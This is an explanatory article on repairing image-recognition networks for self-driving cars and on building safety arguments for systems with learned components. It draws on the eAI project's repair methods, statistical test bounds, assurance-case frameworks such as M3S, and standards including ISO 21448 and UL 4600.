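In the broadest test of these methods, by You and colleagues, methods that retrain or adjust the whole network corrected 14.8% of errors on average, while those that target individual neurons, such as Arachne, NeuRecover and DistrRep, corrected 7.3%. The study covers five image datasets and networks with between 8 and 249 layers. The targeted methods caused slightly fewer regressions (1.72% of test images against 1.94%), but they also lowered overall accuracy by about 1% on average. Jianjun Zhao, who led eAI's Kyushu group, co-wrote the study, so hostility to the project is unlikely to explain these results.

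Some forms of retraining cause fewer regressions than those averages indicate. DeepRepair, which retrains on images restyled to resemble past failures, caused regressions on only 0.48% of test images. The number of regressions may therefore depend on how much the network is changed rather than on which method changes it. Network size also matters, since the search-based methods that change individual neurons corrected hardly any errors on the largest network. Of the 63 combinations of method and dataset that worked, only 11 corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and 10 of those used whole-network methods.

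DistrRep's place in the lowest group for overall accuracy is only weak evidence against it, because it is meant to accept more harmless errors in exchange for fewer dangerous ones, and the study by You and colleagues didn't measure risk. They recommend DistrRep for tasks where it is clear which errors matter most. For their tests they followed DistrRep's public code, which treats vehicles as the important classes in CIFAR-10, and extended that setting to two other datasets. They also note that DistrRep's original evaluation used a single dataset of driving images, BDD100K.

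Results vary so much that an engineer would like to know beforehand whether a repair is likely to work. *Repairs and Breaks Prediction for Deep Neural Networks* proposes predicting a repair's corrections and regressions from how confident or ambiguous the network's answers are, and tests this with four repair methods on ten datasets.

### Repairing Transformers

Most of this work used convolutional networks, the older standard design for image recognition. Transformers, the design behind large language models, now handle much of that task too. *REPTRAN* (Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) extended search-based repair to transformers. The paper came out in July 2026, more than a year after eAI ended, and was partly funded by the project's grant.

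RepTran works on the pair of feed-forward layers in each block of a Transformer. It looks for neurons that are very active on the misclassified images and whose activity varies differently on those images than on correctly classified ones. It combines this information with Arachne's two scores to select 472 parameters in the last block, then searches for better values for them.

Ishimoto and colleagues built 18 fault benchmarks from two collections of everyday images, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Each benchmark is a set of related errors, such as all the images of one class that the network misclassifies as another. On test images not used for the repair, RepTran corrected an average of 74.7% of the target errors, compared with 17.1% for Arachne. It also turned an average of 1.5% of previously correct answers into errors, and 5.7% in the worst case.

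Much of RepTran's gain over Arachne came from changing more parameters. Arachne selected only 11 on average. When the team modified it to select 472, its combined score for corrections and regressions was almost the same as RepTran's (0.908 against 0.914 on CIFAR-100, and 0.811 against 0.814 on Tiny-ImageNet). Ordinary fine-tuning, which trained the same part of the network further until it classified the repair images correctly, was also competitive. Its repair rate was 10% higher than RepTran's and its break rate 20% higher, and it took 84% less time.

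The two percentages are also of groups of very different sizes. In its best case, RepTran corrected 95.2% of the 21 target errors in the test set and broke 0.9% of the about 9,118 correct answers, so it corrected 20 answers and broke about 82. It may have corrected other errors too, which these rates don't count. Leaving those aside, the repair is worthwhile only if each target error is at least four times as dangerous as the average new one. That could easily be true of mistaking a pedestrian for a rider, but the experiment can't show whether it is, because it used everyday photographs, which have no risk levels.

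### Sixteen indicators and a whole car

The project's main result for driving comes from Ishikawa's final report. The team evaluated a model on 16 indicators, each measuring some type of misclassification in driving scenes, and improved more than half of them (at least nine) while meeting the required constraints. The rest stayed the same or got worse within the permitted limits. Ishikawa calls this a proof of concept, and it is evidence that engineers can adjust a network towards several safety requirements at once. The report doesn't give the size of the gains, so a carmaker can't tell from it how much risk the repair removed.

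The NII group was responsible for both drawing up the benchmark and developing repair methods. Carmakers' involvement in the benchmark makes it less likely that the researchers chose errors their tools happened to fix well, but a test by people with no stake in those tools would be stronger evidence. Carmakers also differ in their policies and driving data, so a repair that one company accepts could fail another's limits. NII planned separate demonstrations for individual companies because of these differences.

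Even a good score would cover only one step of driving. Li Calsi and colleagues treat the network as a classifier of objects that the car has already detected, so a pedestrian whom the detector misses doesn't affect the score. The error rates are also hard to translate into accidents, because a camera sees the same pedestrian many times as the car approaches. If a 4% error rate applied independently to each image, the chance of three wrong answers in a row would be 0.0064%. But an unusual pose or a low sun may cause the same mistake in every image, which would keep the chance close to 4%. The effect of an error also depends on the rest of the car. One driving program may brake for anything in its path, while another relies on the label to predict where a person will go.

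## Arguing that a system with a learned component is safe

The danger of a component's error depends on what the rest of the car does next, so a carmaker has to argue that the whole car is safe. Carmakers usually do this with a safety argument, which links a claim such as "this car is safe enough on these roads" to test results and other evidence. Engineers split the claim into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. Splitting the claim is a problem with a learned component, because nobody can list all the ways the component may fail.

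### Breaking down a claim

To argue that a conventional emergency brake is safe, engineers start by listing hazards. One technique is fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it. They then claim that each hazard is under control and support each claim with a design check or a test. If the list is complete and every claim is true, the brake is safe.

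Engineers can start a similar list for an image recogniser, with entries such as fog, rain and night, but they cannot tell when it is complete. In *Continuous Argument Engineering*, Ishikawa and Matsuno (2018) argue that engineers cannot deduce what a learned component can do, or how it will behave on untested inputs. The requirements and the environment are uncertain too. Ishikawa and Matsuno cite Google's photo software, which labelled Black people as gorillas in 2015. A list of hazards drawn up beforehand would probably not have included that error.

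### An argument that stays open

Ishikawa and Matsuno propose accepting this uncertainty and continuing to revise the argument. The poster by Ishikawa, Sugiyama and colleagues shows their approach for an image recogniser. The main claim is that the recogniser is reliable even where it is weak, and one narrower claim is that it is reliable in fog. The diagram has an "open" label and a warning that this breakdown into narrower claims is probably incomplete or highly fragile. Another claim, placed next to the one about fog, is that engineers continuously check whether the breakdown is still valid. The evidence includes experiments and an analysis of data from operation.

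Suppose that cars on the road start to misread scenes when the sun is low. A conventional argument that lists only fog, rain and night would not reveal the problem, because every claim in it would still have evidence. Ishikawa and Matsuno's version also claims that the breakdown into these conditions is valid, and the new data contradict that claim. Engineers then have to add a claim about low sun, and the argument is visibly incomplete until they have evidence for it. They also have to revisit the argument after retraining, since the new model may have different weaknesses.

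Monitoring can miss errors. If a car fails to recognise a pedestrian but does not hit them, it may record no error unless another sensor or the driver notices. Monitoring also provides data only after the cars are on the road, so testing alone must provide enough evidence for the first release.

Ishikawa and Matsuno published this work in September 2018, before eAI's exploratory research began, with partial funding from the ERATO HASUO project. In a 2019 follow-up with Tokumoto, still before the full-scale project, they linked the argument to attributed tests, which measure accuracy by attribute. They tested a publicly available example network for the CIFAR-10 photographs, using hue (a single number for colour) as an attribute, and found an unexpected weakness. They also built a tool that shows which claims currently have support. The follow-up shows that attributed tests can change a safety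 argument, but its experiment used a network for everyday photographs, which is very different from a system in a car.

Each narrower claim also needs a target, because "reliable in fog" is too vague for a test to disprove. *Engineering Problems in Machine Learning Systems*, written by engineers at the car-parts maker Denso, gives illustrative targets that vary with the conditions. In fine weather by day, when there are many pedestrians, the model must recognise 90% of pedestrians and 80% of vehicles. On rainy nights, when there are more vehicles, it must recognise 85% of each.

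### What 2,000 foggy images can support

Suppose a recogniser makes no errors on 2,000 foggy images. The following is an original calculation, not one from the project's papers. If the true error rate is p and the images are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is (1 − p)^2000. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/2000) ≈ 3/2000 = 0.15%.

So the test supports the claim that the recogniser is wrong on at most about 0.15% of foggy images, but not the claim that it is never wrong in fog. A single error among the 2,000 images would raise the bound to about 0.24%.

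Several things can break the assumptions behind this figure:

- The images may not be independent. If they are video frames from 40 drives, and all the frames from a drive tend to succeed or fail together, the test is closer to 40 images than to 2,000. The bound is then about 7%.
- They may not be representative. Pictures of thin morning mist are poor evidence about dense fog at night.
- Engineers may have used them before. If the team kept retraining until the errors on these images disappeared, a perfect score is partly a result of that selection.
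- The model may have changed. The bound applies only to the version that the engineers tested, so they have to test again after a repair, preferably on new images.

Each bound also has up to a 5% chance of being too low. An argument that relies on 20 of them could easily contain a wrong one, even if the engineers made no mistakes.

In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) account for some of these problems in the calculation. In their example, a car must recognise stop signs on German roads. The chance that it misses a sign without giving a warning must be below 0.2%, and they require 99.99% confidence instead of 95%. With 100,000 test images of stop signs, the recogniser must miss fewer than 149. The table shows how this requirement changes as they add factors one by one.

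| Factor added | Highest error rate that testing may leave possible |
|---|---|
| Testing alone | 0.20% |
| 0.05% of uses fall outside the tested conditions, for example in France | 0.15% |
| The system detects at least 30% of the recogniser's misses | 0.21% |
| GPS detects about half of the uses outside the tested conditions | 0.25% |
| 0.1% of the test labels are wrong | 0.15% |

Kläs and colleagues cautiously assume that the recogniser always fails outside the tested conditions and that every wrong label hides a dangerous miss. With testing alone, wrong labels at that rate would cut the permitted number of misses from fewer than 149 to fewer than 64.

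The 0.05% is probably the least well-supported number. Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that it usually has to rely partly on expert judgement. If the experts chose 0.01% instead, the limit in the second row would rise from 0.15% to 0.19% with no extra testing. The calculation also doesn't account for the possibility that the test data are unrepresentative, which may well be the biggest problem for fog.

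### Following one misread sign

A failed test affects the claim it was meant to support, but it may also require a different camera, which costs money, or a change to where the car is allowed to drive itself. Different teams often keep the records of these things separately. A group at Waseda University, one of eAI's partners, developed the Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems (M3S) to connect them. Husen, Washizaki and colleagues described an early version in *Metamodel-Based Multi-View Modeling Framework for Machine Learning Systems* (2023). The group extended the framework in 2024, partly with eAI's grant.

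M3S has six connected views of a system. The table shows them for a case where the model misclassifies a 60 km/h sign as an 80 km/h sign. The traffic-sign example is the group's, but the hazard was added here as an illustration.

| View | What engineers record | Entry for the misread sign |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Business goals, users and costs | The car drives safely on motorways |
| ML task | What the model must do and with what data | Classify traffic signs in camera images |
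| Architecture | The system's parts and their connections | The classifier sends its answer to the model that makes driving decisions |
| Goal | Measurable requirements | At most 2% of "60" signs taken for "80" |
| Safety | Hazards and countermeasures | The car speeds up to 80 where the limit is 60 |
| Argumentation | The safety argument | DNN repair aimed at this error, with its settings |

A shared metamodel defines which entries in one view correspond to which in another. If a test finds that the model misreads 3.8% of "60" signs as "80", the tool marks the 2% requirement as unmet, along with the higher goals that depend on it. Engineers can then set up a repair from within the safety argument, run it and test the new model. The repair settings stay in the argument, so a later reader can see what the team tried.

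The group's case study used 43 classes of German traffic signs and a car that hands control back to the driver outside certain conditions. The best of three models failed some requirements, and neither of two attempted repairs fixed this. After examining the remaining errors, the group judged that some test images were too poor for the conditions in which the car would drive itself. They considered removing the worst images or buying better cameras, and added the costs to the business view.

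This is the kind of connection M3S is for, but removing the images would be risky unless the car can reliably tell when its view is that poor and hand over in time. If it can't, the model passes because the test got easier.

The group also ran an experiment with 13 people in four teams, two of practitioners and academics and two of students. One team of each kind used M3S, while the other worked from a written specification and typed commands. When the teams checked models against the requirements, those with M3S spent about 3 minutes operating the tools, compared with more than 10 and 13 minutes for the others. They spent longer on discussion, however. All four teams then repaired a model:

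| Team | "60" taken for "80" (limit 2%) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Practitioners and academics with M3S | 1.1% | 95% |
| Practitioners and academics without M3S | 2.2% | 96% |
| Students with M3S | 2.0% | 94% |
| Students without M3S | 3.8% | 96% |

Only the teams with M3S met every requirement, although their overall accuracy was slightly lower. This is consistent with M3S helping people concentrate on the errors that mattered. But there were only two teams on each side, and the teams with M3S ran the repair two and three times, while those without it ran it once. Since the repair involves chance, the extra attempts could explain some of the difference. The graphical interface may also have saved time, regardless of the connections between the views.

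Users of M3S were more confident judging how a model affected the overall requirements (88.8% positive answers against 12.5%), but less confident in their repair settings (62.5% against 100%). Some wanted to see more of what the repair was doing. Husen and colleagues had already concluded that the framework depends heavily on the quality of its tools. *Evaluation of The Generality of Multi-view Modeling Framework for ML Systems* (2024) compares an existing case study with a second, on a system that supports diagnosis from medical scans, and reports that M3S could handle the differences between them.

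### Standards and other approaches

Several standards and guidelines address similar problems, including ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022. It covers hazards that arise even when nothing has broken, such as a working camera system misreading a scene. Under the standard, developers should reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios. Ishikawa and Matsuno's "open" label is one way to record that unknown scenarios remain.

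UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles first published in 2020, is even closer to their approach. It requires a safety case, an independent assessment of that case, and indicators that can show during operation that a claim is false. It mostly leaves the choice of engineering methods to the developer.

Japan's quality guidelines give developers more detailed advice on data and models. A consortium on quality assurance for AI products published one set in May 2019, and the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology published another in 2020. The institute asks developers to work out the relevant combinations of conditions and check that their data cover them. Attributed tests could supply much of the evidence for that coverage. The eAI methods are best seen as ways to meet such standards, since a carmaker that must produce a safety case still needs a method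 for building and updating it.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is a more recent proposal that also covers generative AI. It reviews 112 studies and presents reusable templates for claims, arguments and evidence, and four patterns for common problems. One pattern is for hazards that developers discover only through testing. Another is for systems that keep changing. After each update, developers have to show that they followed the change procedure, that safety test results have not become significantly worse, and that operational indicators are within preset limits.

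This is more specific than Ishikawa and Matsuno's diagram and easier to reuse, but the second requirement is flawed because "not significantly worse" is easiest to show with a small test. If the old model gets 90 of 100 foggy images right and the new one gets 82 of another 100, the difference isn't statistically significant at the usual 5% level, although the error rate has nearly doubled. It would be better to set the largest acceptable drop in accuracy and require developers to show that the real drop is smaller.

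### Tidy arguments and weak evidence

Critics often object that a neat structure can make weak evidence in a safety argument look strong. The case study by Lee and colleagues is a good example. A government pilot replaced one of two human reviewers of supplier bids with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. Bids have no definitive correct scores, so Lee and colleagues argued that the new arrangement was no worse than the old one. In 200 synthetic cases, inconsistency between reviewers was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two humans. The argument has a clear claim, a comparison, a 5% limit and a statistical test.

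But a human and an AI can agree on a bad score, so consistency doesn't show that the scores are right. The statement of evidence also compares the wrong number with the limit. It uses the inconsistency itself, 2.8%, whereas the argument defines the quantity as the difference between the two arrangements, −0.2 percentage points. Both numbers are below the 5% limit, so the conclusion doesn't change, but a reader who looks only at the argument's structure could easily miss the error.

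The main defence of explicit arguments is that they make weak evidence easier to find. Here, a critic can point to the exact step where agreement is used in place of correctness. A long report that only concludes that the system is safe might never state that step. Ishikawa and Matsuno's open points also help, because they let an engineer admit that an argument is unfinished. Kläs and colleagues require stricter testing when the data is poor in certain ways, rather than only listing those problems as caveats.

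The reply seems right, but it depends on who reads the argument. In the Waseda experiment, only the team of practitioners and academics using M3S stopped to discuss whether the models' logic was correct. That is slight evidence that a clear layout encourages scrutiny. However, they were checking models that others had prepared, and they had no product to sell. A developer close to a release date has much less reason to look for gaps, so UL 4600's requirement for an independent assessment is especially important.
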